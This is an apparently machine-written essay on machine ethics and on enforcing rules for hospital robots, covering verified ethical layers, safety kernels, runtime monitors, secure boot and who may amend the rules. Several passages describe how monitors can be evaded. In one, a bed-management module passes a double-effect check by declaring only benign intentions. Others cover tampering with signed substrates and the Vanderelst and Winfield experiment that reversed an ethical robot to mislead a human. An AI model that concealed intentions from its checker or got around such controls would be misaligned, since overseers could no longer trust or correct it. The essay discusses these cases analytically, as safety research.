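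The later study, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, dealt with a new version of the Ethical Layer for NAO robots. They rewrote its decision module as explicit rules about the robot's beliefs, so that people could read its reasons and a program could translate the rules for a model checker. They verified three properties, modelled on Asimov's laws:

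- The robot chooses a task that endangers the human only if the alternative is worse for the human.
- It chooses a task that takes it further from its ordered destination only if the alternative puts the human in more danger.
- It chooses a task that is more dangerous for itself only if the alternative is worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and each property took between 43 and 52 seconds to verify. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the program after a week. They then added assumptions about how tasks compare, for instance that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is safer than C. This reduced the model to 1,708,076 states, and each property took between 64 and 76 hours to verify.

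A third task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, even with the added assumptions. Bremner and colleagues argue that verifying the layer with three tasks is enough, because the layer adds three of its own when the original ones would endanger the human. In their experiments, however, the layer compared up to five tasks at once.

Without the assumptions, the model checker quickly found a case in which the module selected no task. Bremner and colleagues show informally that the assumptions follow from basic facts about objects in space, and suggest that a monitor could check for violations while the robot is running.

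The proof covers a model of the module's rules, not the Python program that ran on the robot. During model checking, the simulation that predicts where people will walk could return any answer, so the result holds even if the predictions are wrong, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that because the world is unpredictable, verification can establish that a robot acts "for the right reasons" but not that things will turn out well.

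### Correct code and wrong rules

All these proofs compare a program with a specification that somebody wrote. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the kernel has no more bugs than its specification. They add that no formal proof can fully establish that a system is the right one, because "the right system" is an idea in people's heads. In response, they proved that the specification has properties users want, such as keeping one program from altering another's data.

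A hospital could do the same for a substrate, for example by proving that under the robot's rules no patient receives more than the prescribed daily dose. This would catch many mistakes in the rules, but it would not help a patient whose doctor typed 100 milligrams instead of 10, or a dying patient who needs more than the prescription allows when the doctor can't be reached.

Even a short formula can express the wrong rule. The formula that Bremner and colleagues print for their first property requires that the chosen task not be the safer one for the human, which is the opposite of the explanation beside it. The error is presumably in the paper and not in the verified model, since a robot that protected people would violate the printed formula. But a checker given that formula would still enforce it.

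Mathematicians face a milder form of the problem. In 2000 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, helped to verify some of the code behind the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. This did not show that the code's specification was correct. Gonthier saw no solution except to formalise the proof of the entire theorem, which took until 2005. Readers then had to judge only the statement of the theorem, which is short and uncontroversial, instead of the code's specification.

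Ethics has no such statement to work back from. One of the four ethical codes in the 2006 hospital example is a harsh utilitarian one, under which a robot ought to end a patient's life support so that five other people can receive her organs. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted hospitals to reject this code, but their method works with whatever code the human overseers select. A robot running it on a verified kernel could present a valid certificate for ending the patient's life support.

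## Which ethical rules a monitor can enforce

A hospital could write all its rules correctly and run them on a verified kernel, yet still be unable to enforce some of them by checking the robot's commands. Such a check can stop the robot from handing over morphine, but it can do much less about a robot that stands still while a patient chokes.

In *Kernels for Safety?*, John Rushby (1989) asked whether a security kernel could guarantee properties other than security, above all safety. He concluded that it could to a limited extent, because a kernel can guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur. A fault of commission is doing something that should not be done, such as giving a patient the wrong drug, while a fault of omission is failing to do something that should be done, such as not giving the patient the right drug.

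### What a kernel can rule out

Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, explained why a kernel cannot prevent omissions. A kernel influences the programs above it only by withholding facilities. If it offers no way to open the drug cabinet at night, and no other way exists, no program can open it then. But the kernel cannot make a program open the cabinet in the morning. Rushby thought that the behaviours a kernel can control this way mostly concern communication. It can isolate two programs, permit only certain channels between them, or enforce an order such as "ready, aim, fire", but it cannot ensure that the aiming program aims well.

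Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's formal statement of what the designers of such a kernel generally have to prove:

∀σ ∈ op*: P(σ)

Here op is the set of all operations, inside or outside the kernel, and op* is the set of all finite sequences of them. The formula means that the safety condition P holds after every sequence σ, even a foolish or malicious one. Since op* includes the empty sequence, P must also hold before anyone has done anything, which rules out a condition such as "The patient has had his tablets."

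Ammann also infers that the kernel must control everything P mentions and that nothing outside the kernel may make P false. "The gripper is closed" could qualify, but "the patient is comfortable" could not, because pain can return even when the robot performs no operation.

### Two safety kernels

Ammann, at George Mason University, tested the idea on traffic lights. Their operation looks simple, but the source code of a controller can exceed 10 megabytes. In Ammann's design, the other software can change a light only by calling the kernel, which enforces four rules:

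- Of any two conflicting directions, at least one has a red light.
- A light may leave red only after the conflicting lights have been red for a set time.
- A light may leave yellow only after a set time.
- After an error, the lights must stay in a flashing mode for a minimum period.

The first three rules do not apply in the flashing mode that follows a start-up or an error. Ammann applied the kernel to a published program that could switch a light from green straight to red, a fault other researchers had found. The kernel would have blocked that command even if nobody had found the fault.

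Ammann left out a minimum time for green lights because an ambulance must be able to cut one short. A separate hardware unit that watches the lamps still handled short circuits. The kernel has no rule that a light must ever turn green, so all four of its rules hold even if every light stays red forever, although Ammann notes that an interruption of service is itself a safety concern at a junction.

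John Knight and Kevin Wika of the University of Virginia worked with two more dangerous systems. One was an experimental device for brain surgery, in which six superconducting electromagnets steer a small magnet through the patient's brain. The other was the university's research reactor. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, they counted 42 safety rules for the surgical device and, in a preliminary list, 43 for the reactor.

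Many of these rules are limits. Any current the software requests must be between −100 and +100 amperes, the total X-ray dose during an operation must stay below 100 millirem, and the reactor's control rods must not rise faster than 1.5 millimetres a second. Others require an action. If the magnet moves faster than 2 millimetres a second, or the cameras stop detecting it while it is moving, the currents must go to zero. If the reactor's power exceeds 125 per cent of the maximum, the control rods must drop to shut the reactor down.

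A kernel that controls the equipment can carry out duties like these because each one is a single fixed command. Another reactor rule is harder to carry out because it requires the position of the regulating rod to change at least once a second in response to the power output. The kernel would have to keep calculating the right position, which is ordinarily the controller's job.

Knight and Wika sorted the rules into twelve categories and chose the six most closely tied to device operation for their prototype. They left out the rest because the benefits were smaller and the extra rules would have raised costs and hurt performance and quality assurance. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight (1994) likewise selected rules partly by how they would affect the kernel's simplicity and verifiability. Wika concluded in a later dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety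 Policies*, that a kernel could feasibly enforce a significant set of rules directly related to device operation, and that a program could generate the kernel's source code from a written specification of those rules.

By that standard, most of a hospital's ethical rules would be poor candidates for a monitor to enforce. To check a rule about consent or neglect, a monitor would need facts about people rather than the single device reading that is enough for a rule about amperes.

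### Violations that show at a definite point

Rushby's argument was informal and concerned kernels. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gave a general result for any monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a rule. The class includes security kernels, reference monitors and firewalls. Schneider treats a run of the program as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and shows that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if all of the following hold:

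- Whether a run obeys the rule depends on that run alone, not on other runs the program might have had.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, even when nobody's safety is at stake. It is usually described as a requirement that no "bad thing" ever happens. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens.

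Schneider illustrates the limit with a customer who pays for a service. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can block the seller from doing anything except providing the service. But the seller can still stop, so no monitor of this kind can guarantee that the customer is served. A hospital could use the same method when the patient in bed 12 calls for help, by refusing every command that does not move the robot towards bed 12. A working robot would then probably go there, but one whose planner had crashed would send no commands and so break no rule. Rushby had considered such "positive" effects, where a kernel leaves only one way to proceed, and judged them secondary to the effect of blocking the others.

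Schneider's result also implies that forbidding more of a robot's runs never violates an enforceable rule. In the extreme case, a robot that never moves obeys every rule a halting monitor can enforce.

Some safety properties cannot be enforced. Schneider noted that a monitor cannot stop time, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues built this into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They compare a rule that forbids any login for three time units after a failure with one that requires a delivery within three time units of every request, as long as the system keeps running. Both rules have a definite moment of violation. The monitor can enforce the first by refusing the login, but it cannot enforce the second because the violation occurs when the clock passes the deadline, which the monitor cannot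 prevent.

Basin and colleagues also proved that if designers describe their rules with finite-state patterns, a program can determine which rules are enforceable and build the monitor. No program can do this in every case for context-free languages, which are more expressive. The Rensselaer group's deontic cognitive event calculus is even more expressive, so its users cannot count on such a test.

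### Consent, inaction and fairness

The table applies these results to rules a hospital might want, on the assumption that the robot can refuse its own actions but cannot stop time from passing or control the patients.

| Rule | When a violation shows | Can a halting monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Give no drug without consent | When the robot gives the drug | Yes |
| Answer every call eventually | Never, since help could still come | No |
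| Answer every call within three minutes | When the three minutes run out | No |
| Let nobody come to harm through inaction | When the harm occurs | No |
| At the end of the month, no patient has had over three visits more than another | At midnight on the last day | No |
| At no time has any patient had over three visits more than another | When a further visit exceeds the limit | Yes |
| Treat a patient as the robot would have treated one of another ethnicity | Not in any single run | No |

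The consent rule is the best suited to a monitor. The monitor needs little more than a record of whether each patient has agreed, and it blocks the robot from giving the drug to a patient who has not. The difficulty is defining what counts as giving a drug. Schneider warns, about a similar rule on sending messages, that there may be many ways to perform an action and that the designer has to identify all of them. A robot can hand over tablets, start a drip, stir a powder into tea or leave an open bottle on the bedside table.

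A patient can also withdraw consent during treatment. If she does so while a drip is running, the monitor cannot restore compliance by refusing further commands, because the pump may keep running without them. Someone then has a duty to act by switching it off.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule about inaction from Asimov's laws, for a reason that the distinction between safety and liveness does not capture. If a patient falls while the robot stands by, the violation is complete when she hits the floor, and nothing later undoes it. But the monitor could not have blocked her fall, and halting the robot a second earlier would only have prevented it from helping.

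Whether a monitor can enforce fairness depends on how the hospital defines it. If fairness means roughly equal numbers of visits by the end of the month, a halting monitor may not detect a violation until midnight on the last day, when it is too late to correct. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that the difference between patients' visit counts must never exceed three. This guarantees the original rule but forbids some acceptable months, such as one in which a patient needs five visits during a bad night and the others catch up later.

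Fairness can also mean that a patient's ethnicity makes no difference to his treatment. Checking this rule means comparing what the robot did with what it would have done for a patient of another ethnicity, so even a perfect record of the month can't show whether the robot followed it. Schneider shows that rules about information flow also depend on such comparisons, and points out that monitors enforce a stricter rule instead. For example, a hospital could deny the robot access to the ethnicity field, though names and addresses might still reveal a patient's ethnicity.

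### Monitors that insert and hold back actions

A monitor can suppress a program's actions or insert its own, as well as halt the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that monitors with these abilities can enforce a larger class of rules than monitors that can only halt a program. They named this class infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to compliance, so it may be temporarily out of compliance.

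One of their examples is a rule that a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions but reports to the program that they have succeeded. When the program performs the audit, the monitor releases everything at once, much as a database completes either all of a transaction or none of it. A hospital robot could have a similar rule for its register of controlled drugs. The monitor would either delay the command to open the cabinet until the robot had made the entry, or make the entry itself.

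The method has limits that matter a great deal for robots. Ligatti and colleagues explain that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email if the program then waits for the reply. Most physical actions present the same problem. A monitor can't simulate giving a patient a painkiller if the robot's next step is to ask whether the pain has gone. Some actions also have a different effect if delayed, and the monitor may be unable to perform others, for instance because it lacks a secret key.

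Overlapping duties also cause problems. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, but always opens another before closing the last. Each file gets closed, but at least one is always open, so a monitor that waits until all are closed never releases anything. A ward robot that accepts each new errand before finishing the previous one creates the same problem.

These monitors react to what a program attempts, which matters most when the robot fails to act. If the planner has crashed and attempts nothing, the monitor has nothing to edit. Designers can also give the monitor a clock and sensor readings so that it can act when three minutes have passed without a response. The monitor would then start actions as well as filter them.

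### When stopping does harm

Halting is harmless in Schneider's model because it only ends the run, but halting a robot during surgery may leave the patient bleeding.

A monitor that works by halting the robot can enforce a rule only if the rule permits the robot to stop at any point before a violation. The rule "never leave a patient with an open wound" does not meet this condition. The sequence "cut, repair, close" obeys it, but halting after "cut" breaks it. Schneider's conditions exclude such rules because a later step can correct a violation.

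A surgical robot needs rules of both kinds, and they can conflict. Suppose the hospital corrects its records halfway through a knee operation, and the patient turns out to have consented to surgery on the other knee. A monitor that enforces consent by halting the robot would leave the wound open. The patient didn't consent to having this wound closed either, but he would presumably want the robot or a surgeon to close it before stopping.

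Rushby distinguishes machines that have no safe alternative to normal service, with aircraft flight control as the main example, from machines that must avoid specific events, such as the accidental release of a weapon. Refusing to act works well for the weapon but can be fatal for the aircraft. A hospital robot can move from one kind to the other within minutes. Doing nothing is safe before the first incision, but afterward the robot may need to press on an artery to keep the patient safe.

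Where a safe state exists, designers can make it the default. Rushby describes an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a protection program that shuts down a nuclear reactor if certain combinations of measurements exceed their limits. A careful programmer has the program begin by marking every measurement as dangerous and then clear them one at a time, so the worst a stall can do is shut down a healthy reactor. If the program began by marking every measurement as normal, a stall might leave a dangerous one unmarked.

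No single default works for a whole surgical operation. The substrate could settle questions such as consent before the first cut. After that, it could replace a forbidden movement with a safe one instead of halting, perhaps by switching to a simple backup controller. To choose the safe movement, it has to track the stage of the operation.

### Double effect and the module's intentions

In every rule so far, a violation consists of something that happens or fails to happen. Some ethical principles also depend on why an agent acts. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers have long used for dilemmas in which every way out does some harm, is the principle that the Rensselaer group has worked out most fully. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, permit an action with both good and bad effects if it meets these conditions:

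- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its net benefit exceeds a set amount.
- The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not the means to the good ones.
- The agent would rather not have had to act at all.

They formalised all but the last, which requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances. They chose the doctrine partly because experiments had found that people's judgements follow it whatever their background, and partly because it is central to many legal systems.

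Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their program on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push that person in front of the trolley to stop it. To decide whether the death is a means of saving the two people, the program removes every premise that mentions something involved in the death and checks whether their survival still follows. If it doesn't, the program counts the death as a means. They call this definition "far from perfect", but it gave the expected answers that the agent may divert the trolley but may not push the person. This check took about half a second for diverting the trolley and 0.055 seconds for the push.

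The doctrine's condition on intentions is the hard one for a monitor to enforce. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One does so only to spare the person, while the other has learned to like killing dogs. The doctrine permits the first car's action and condemns the second's, yet both cars send the same commands to the steering.

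The same can happen with morphine, which relieves pain but in a large dose can also stop a patient's breathing. Suppose a pain-relief module and a module that manages free beds both request a large dose for a dying man. Only the pain-relief module's goals include his surviving the night, but the substrate can't detect this difference from the commands, which specify the same drug, dose and arm movement.

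Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge the problem, writing that complete black boxes will be "impossible to verify" against the doctrine. One could have the system state its intentions, but that means relying on its honesty. They therefore set a "gray-box" requirement that the system at least make its intentions and prohibitions available. A classical planner can easily comply because it receives its goal as an explicit formula. It is much less clear how other systems would. They also argue that one can't work out intentions from the values a system assigns to outcomes. Most people would value winning a million dollars highly, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is.

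The formal version requires a proof that the agent intends at least one good effect, but for the bad effects it requires only that no proof of intention exists. The bed-management module could therefore pass by reporting that it intends to relieve pain and omitting its other intentions. A module with an incomplete declaration would pass for the same reason.

In the paper on mass shootings, Bringsjord and colleagues extend the requirement to people. They say an AI that guards a gun should be able to learn what the person holding it intends, but they do not describe how it would find out, and a murderer would have good reason to lie.

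A substrate might lose little by dropping the condition on intentions. In the trolley simulations, the two actions differed only in whether the death was a means, which a substrate can check from its knowledge of causes and effects. The car example suggests that using the condition as a veto could even do harm, because if a substrate blocked the second car's swerve for its bad motive, the car would hit the person. The motive still matters, since a car that likes killing dogs will look for more chances to do so, but that is a reason to take the car off the road afterwards.

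### A substrate that acts

The 2015 ethical substrate can only approve or reject proposed actions, so it cannot make an idle robot meet an obligation.

The substrate can do more than monitor a running program. Schneider excluded theorem provers from his result on monitors because they analyse what a program could do, not only what it has done so far, and he left open how much a mechanism gains from that information. When a hospital installs a call-answering module, the substrate could require a proof that the module answers every call, and reject the module without one. A valid proof would establish a liveness property that no halting monitor can enforce. However, the proof would have to cover the module's actual code, and it would assume that the robot's wheels and battery keep working.

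The other reply is that a substrate that can reason can also plan. In the trolley simulations, the program derived the agent's intention to save the two people from its obligation to save them. A planner could take such an intention as its goal, and the Rensselaer group has a planner, Spectra, built from automated reasoning. If a patient fell, the substrate would infer a duty to help, make a plan and take control of the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield's Ethical Layer did something similar when it sent its robot to block the other robot's path.

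This would let the substrate enforce rules against failing to act, but it would lose the simplicity that made a reference monitor attractive. Ammann's kernel needs only the colours of the lights and a clock. A substrate that helps a fallen patient has to tell a fall from a physiotherapy exercise, choose between lifting her and fetching somebody, and move an arm around her safely. Every program used for these tasks becomes part of the trusted computing base.

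An acting substrate could also introduce faults of its own. A false alarm in a halting monitor leaves the robot idle, which is usually a nuisance and sometimes dangerous. The same error in an acting substrate may cause the robot to pull a healthy patient off the floor in the middle of her exercises. The substrate may also need the arm while another module is using it to lift someone else, and it would then have to choose which patient to help.

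Designers could avoid much of this by giving the substrate a few duties with fixed responses, as in Knight and Wika's rules for the magnet. For example, the substrate could alert a nurse if a patient's call goes unanswered for three minutes. This requires a clock, a record of calls and a connection to the nurses' station, and a false alarm would only make someone walk down the corridor unnecessarily. The robot would still do nothing for a patient who is choking and cannot call.

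## Keeping the substrate from being removed or rewritten

An ethical substrate can block a syringe or call a nurse only while it remains installed. The stolen robot in the 2015 chapter lost its ethics because its ethical software ran above the operating system. Thieves can often replace the operating system too, so moving the ethical software into it is not enough. The hardware must also refuse to run software installed by unauthorized people.

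### From a key in the chip to the motors

The usual method uses digital signatures. The maker keeps a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to calculate a signature for each program. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has altered the program since. The robot stores only the public key, so a thief who takes the robot apart still can't sign programs.

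A thief could still replace the stored public key, so makers fix it in hardware. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid robot security, gives the example of NVIDIA's Jetson computers. Their first start-up program is built into the chip, and fuses determine which signatures it accepts.

When the robot is switched on, this program checks the signature on the next program before running it, and that program does the same for the one after it. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University calls this a chain of trust. On a robot with an ethical substrate, the chain would run from the chip to the kernel, then to the substrate and its rules, and then to the modules. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) adds that a system should also detect unauthorised changes and recover from them.

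The chain stops thieves who can overwrite the storage but cannot sign software. It doesn't stop attackers who exploit a flaw in a signed program while it is running, because a signature shows that a program is unchanged, not that it is correct. It also can't stop the maker from signing a substrate that approves everything. The robot's sensors remain exposed too, and Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From bits to atoms* that attacks on perception can lead to unsafe actions.

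Signatures on modules stop an intruder from installing an altered copy of COLT, the empathy module in the 2015 story, but they would not have stopped COLT itself, which its makers would have signed in good faith. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* describes how the manufacturer authenticates and the owner authorises an update to firmware, the low-level software in a device. COLT would have received both approvals, since Illium's chief robotics officer wanted it, but neither would have established whether the module would lead a robot to sell drugs.

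Other machines can also require evidence that the robot's software is intact. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* describes measured boot, which records a digest of each program (a short number calculated from its contents) in a trusted place such as a security chip. Measured boot doesn't block any program, but somebody can check the record later. In remote attestation, the chip signs the record and sends it to another computer. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026), a ROS 2 robot had to use such a chip to prove its identity before joining a fleet's network, which added 314 milliseconds to start-up. To prove that its substrate was intact, a robot would also have to send the record of its software.

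A hospital could then program its drug cabinet to open only for robots with an intact substrate, so anyone who tampered with a robot would lose access to the cabinet. The stolen military robot, however, can fire its gun without a network connection.

The remaining measure is meant to stop thieves who discard the robot's computer and connect their own to the motors. Each motor controller would ignore any command without a valid signature from the substrate. The controllers would need protection too, because they run their own software. TechTarget notes that hard disks have separate firmware that may need its own chain of trust, and *SoK* describes signed configurations for the programmable chips that control motors. Thieves would then have to replace the electronics at every joint. A well-funded group might do so, or might simply remove the gun from the robot.

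A signed command shows where the command came from, but not whether anyone wanted the result. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that use a language model as their planner, ties commands to a human decision. An authorised operator signs a mission, supervisors can co-sign riskier operations, and a gate rejects any action outside the mission's policy. This can stop a planner from acting on instructions it read on a poster, but it can't stop an operator from signing a harmful mission. The guarantees also no longer hold if an attacker compromises the gate, and they depend on a trusted computing base with nine parts, including a clock, a key store and the program that estimates the robot's state.

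### The owner as adversary

These measures mostly protect an ordinary computer's owner from intruders, but in a robot with an ethical substrate they also have to protect patients from the owner, who has the manuals, plenty of time and perhaps a second robot to experiment on.

An owner can get around the substrate without breaking the chain of trust. If the maker issues a stricter limit on sedatives and the hospital has to authorise the update, the hospital can keep the old limit by doing nothing. The maker could give each version an expiry date, but if the maker went bankrupt, the hospital's robots would no longer start once their version expired.

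Many owners also have good reasons to change the software, such as repairing a fault or replacing a module that nobody maintains. The signature check cannot distinguish these owners from one who wants to skip safeguards to save time or money.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that re-engineering the stolen robot would be impossible if it had an ethical substrate. With every measure in place, re-engineering would be slow and expensive rather than impossible. That would probably stop a hospital's IT department, but perhaps not a well-funded terrorist organisation.

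### Turning an ethical robot against its user

Thieves may want to remove the ethical software, but others might prefer to keep it and reverse its purpose. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how hard such a reversal would be, using two NAO robots and a version of their Ethical Layer.

The experiments imitated a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. The arena had two buttons, one right and one wrong. The robot with the layer knew which was which. The other robot, which stood in for a human, started towards one without knowing. About once a second, the layer compared five options: do nothing, go to either button, or point at either button. For each option, it predicted where both robots would end up and scored each robot by its distance from the wrong button. A robot scores about 0.08 on the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away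 from it.

The three experiments differed in a single line of code, which determined whose score counted:

| Robot | What it maximised | If the "human" headed for the right button | If the "human" headed for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | It did nothing | It pointed to the right button, and the human changed course |
| Competitive | Its own score | It went there itself and blocked the human | It went to the right button and let the human lose |
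| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | It pointed to the wrong button, and the human changed course | It did nothing |

The minus sign makes −0.08 the best available result and −1 the worst, so the aggressive robot steers the human towards the wrong button. The experiments don't show how easily a robot could mislead real people, because the second robot was programmed to follow any pointing.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) show that a robot that can predict what will help somebody can use the same ability to predict what will hurt them. In the published version of their paper, they argue that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" because a small number of rules governs their behaviour. They imagine hackers changing the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars.

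How far this applies to an ethical substrate depends on its design. The Ethical Layer selects the robot's action, so reversing its score makes it select the most harmful one. If a substrate only approves or rejects proposals, reversing it would let harmful proposals through, but another module would still have to make them. A substrate that makes its own plans would be as exposed as the Ethical Layer. In either case, the signature has to cover the rules as well as the program. Otherwise, an attacker could swap the robot's lists of obligatory and forbidden acts without changing the theorem prover, which would enforce the reversed rules just as reliably.

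In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), Winfield suggested that a robot should contact a secure server, which would issue a "cryptographic ethics ticket" to enable its ethical functions. If this check fails, the 2016 version of the paper disables the whole robot, while the 2018 version disables only the ethics and lets the robot keep running. The 2018 version would give the thieves in the NATO story the robot they want, so it makes sense only if a corrupted ethical robot is more dangerous than one with no ethics. The 2016 version is safer against thieves, but a network fault could stop every robot in a hospital, including one that is holding a patient.

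In 2016 Winfield thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks. By 2018, when Robohub published *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. The experiments were the same, so his view changed because he weighed the risks differently.

In both versions of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot solve the problem and that governments need to legislate. They expect the most determined hackers to steal the keys, and they see no technical remedy for a dishonest manufacturer. They also argue that people must always be responsible for a robot's behaviour, since robots are only tools.

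### An immutable code and its mistakes

Vanderelst and Winfield thought makers should at least hard-code a robot's ethics so that neither users nor support engineers could adjust them. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer went further, answering the hacking objection with a proposal to bring machine ethics down to "an immutable hardware level". They had already planned this for robots and saw no reason why it could not work for weapons, but they did not describe the hardware.

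Making the ethical rules themselves immutable would prevent anyone from corrupting them, but also from correcting them. The group's own work suggests that corrections would be needed soon. By 2021 the group had still not formalised one condition of the doctrine of double effect, that the agent would rather not have had to act. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, no earlier rigorous treatment of the doctrine had discussed this condition.

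Their gun simulations also needed a formal reason why killing is wrong, which they admit is difficult to state. Their rule forbids preventing another human from achieving their goals unless double effect overrides the prohibition. This works against a gunman, but a hospital robot with the same rule would need a proof under double effect each time it kept a confused patient from wandering through a fire door. If the maker had built the rule into a chip, correcting it would mean replacing the chip in every robot.

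The makers could instead fix only the reasoning method in hardware and leave the rules open to change, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expected to change their logic too. In 2015 they called their approach "admittedly deficient" because it made no provision for emotions such as empathy, and they planned to extend the logic to include them. A chip built with the 2015 logic would lack that extension. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that makers often install firmware permanently, so a device may receive few or no updates in its lifetime.

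A more practical interpretation makes only the public key and the first start-up program immutable, as on the Jetson. The rules would be ordinary signed files. Thieves could not alter them without replacing hardware, but whoever held the private key could still correct them. This answers the hacking objection about as well as fixed rules would, but it gives the key holder a great deal of power.

### Who may amend the code

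The substrate cannot be the one to approve changes to its own rules. Under the 2015 proposal, it should certify every change to the robot's software, but its consistency test is unreliable for changes to those rules. Suppose the rules forbid the robot to report a nurse's dosing errors, and the hospital decides that it must report them. If engineers add the new duty while the old ban is in place, the test detects a contradiction, and the substrate may discard the correction. If they delete the ban first, the change passes. But deleting every ban would also pass, because removing statements never creates a contradiction.

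In *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz propose an "ethical core" just above the hardware and argue that the system should not have the authority to revise its principles. They are concerned about systems that learn. For example, a household robot that stops cleaning out of concern for a child's pain should not be able to change how it interprets "child" or "pain".

The manufacturer is the obvious candidate to hold the key, since it knows the software and can correct a whole fleet overnight. But Vanderelst and Winfield warn that an unscrupulous manufacturer could add subtle behaviours that exploit vulnerable users, and they cite Volkswagen's cheating in diesel emissions tests. They think reputational risk would be a significant deterrent and that standards for ethical robot design would help, but neither would do much to stop someone who stole the key.

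An owner knows the patients and could adapt the rules to a hospice or a children's ward. But in the 2015 story the owner is Illium, which installed COLT to protect its profits. A hospital short of staff might be tempted to let its robots give sedatives more freely. Even an honest owner can choose a dangerous setting by mistake, which is partly why Vanderelst and Winfield would not allow adjustable settings.

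A regulator may be too close to the companies it regulates, even though it doesn't sell robots or staff hospital wards itself. Mick Ashby's *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator had long delegated some of its authority to Boeing employees. After the first crash, in October 2018, it told airlines about new procedures but did not ground the aircraft. A second crash five months later killed 157 people. A government could also use the key for its own purposes, for example by ordering hospital robots to report patients who lack residence permits.

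The robot could require signatures from two or three of these parties, as *AuthGuard-R* lets supervisors co-sign a risky operation. No single party could then corrupt the code, but any party whose signature was essential could block a correction. Designers could let a single party tighten the rules but require everyone's agreement to loosen them. This works for a rule about firing a gun, but a tighter rule on morphine can leave a dying patient in pain.

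### Ashby's ethics modules

Ashby proposes that public authorities issue and sign the ethics modules, which would work like device drivers. Without a valid gun-law module, for example, the robot's gun would not fire. The modules would follow the laws of a particular country or state, so a robot would switch modules when it crossed a border. Each module would rank its rules, and the modules themselves would be ranked to resolve conflicts, such as those between national and state law. If the robot detected an invalid module or a broken rule, it would, if necessary, enter a fail-safe mode, preserve the evidence and notify the manufacturer or the authorities.

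A central issuing authority could also update every robot, even if its maker had gone bankrupt. Ashby contrasts this with Android, where Google left security updates to each device's maker, and reports that 87 per cent of Android devices were insecure in 2015.

The arrangement would also clarify who is liable. In Ashby's example, a self-driving car enters India and hits a cow to avoid hitting a dog. If the car failed to activate the Indian traffic module, its manufacturer might be liable. If the module was active but ranked cows too low, the manufacturer would not be liable, but an earlier version of *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* suggests that the module's provider might be.

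The main technical drawback is that a mistake in one module, or the theft of one signing key, could affect every robot in the country at once. Ashby also suggests encoding the highest-level laws in hardware, which brings back the problem of correcting them. Asimov's First Law, which Ashby gives as an example of an ethical rule, forbids a robot to injure a human being, so it would prohibit a surgical robot from making an incision.

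Ashby believes robots do not need to resolve ethical dilemmas because lawmakers can settle them in advance. A law-abiding robot might therefore obey evil laws, such as those of Nazi Germany, which Ashby accepts as a problem for politics. Bringsjord and colleagues instead want AI to act ethically even where local laws are "wildly divergent from standard Occidental ethical theories". A hospital robot built on their principle might refuse to hand a patient over to the secret police. It might also refuse to carry out a law on assisted dying that an elected parliament had passed. The hospital could not change this, because the chain of trust would prevent it from altering the maker's code.

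## Learned controllers running above the substrate

A hospital that cannot alter its robots' substrate can still install new modules above it, and many of these would now be neural networks. A network learns its behaviour from examples, so its code is mostly a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what rules it follows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not regard this as an obstacle, since they accept any module that comes with a declaration, even one that makes its choices at random.

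The ethical substrate has to check modules before installation and approve actions while the robot runs. If a module is a neural network, checking it before installation is much harder. Approving its actions may be no harder, because a monitor can evaluate an action without analyzing the software that proposed it.

### Judging the action and not its source

Anderson's reference monitor does not depend on the internal workings of the programs it checks, and a substrate can treat a neural network the same way. If a wheel speed of 40 is too fast for a doorway, it is too fast whether a planner or a neural network chose it.

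Aircraft designers already use this reasoning. As Rushby (2009) explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, they commonly pair a complex operational channel, such as an autopilot, with a much simpler monitor that looks for safety violations and triggers recovery. Industry guidelines suggest that such a pair can reach Level A, the most demanding assurance level, with an operational channel that meets only Level C, provided that the monitor and any software coordinating the two meet Level A.

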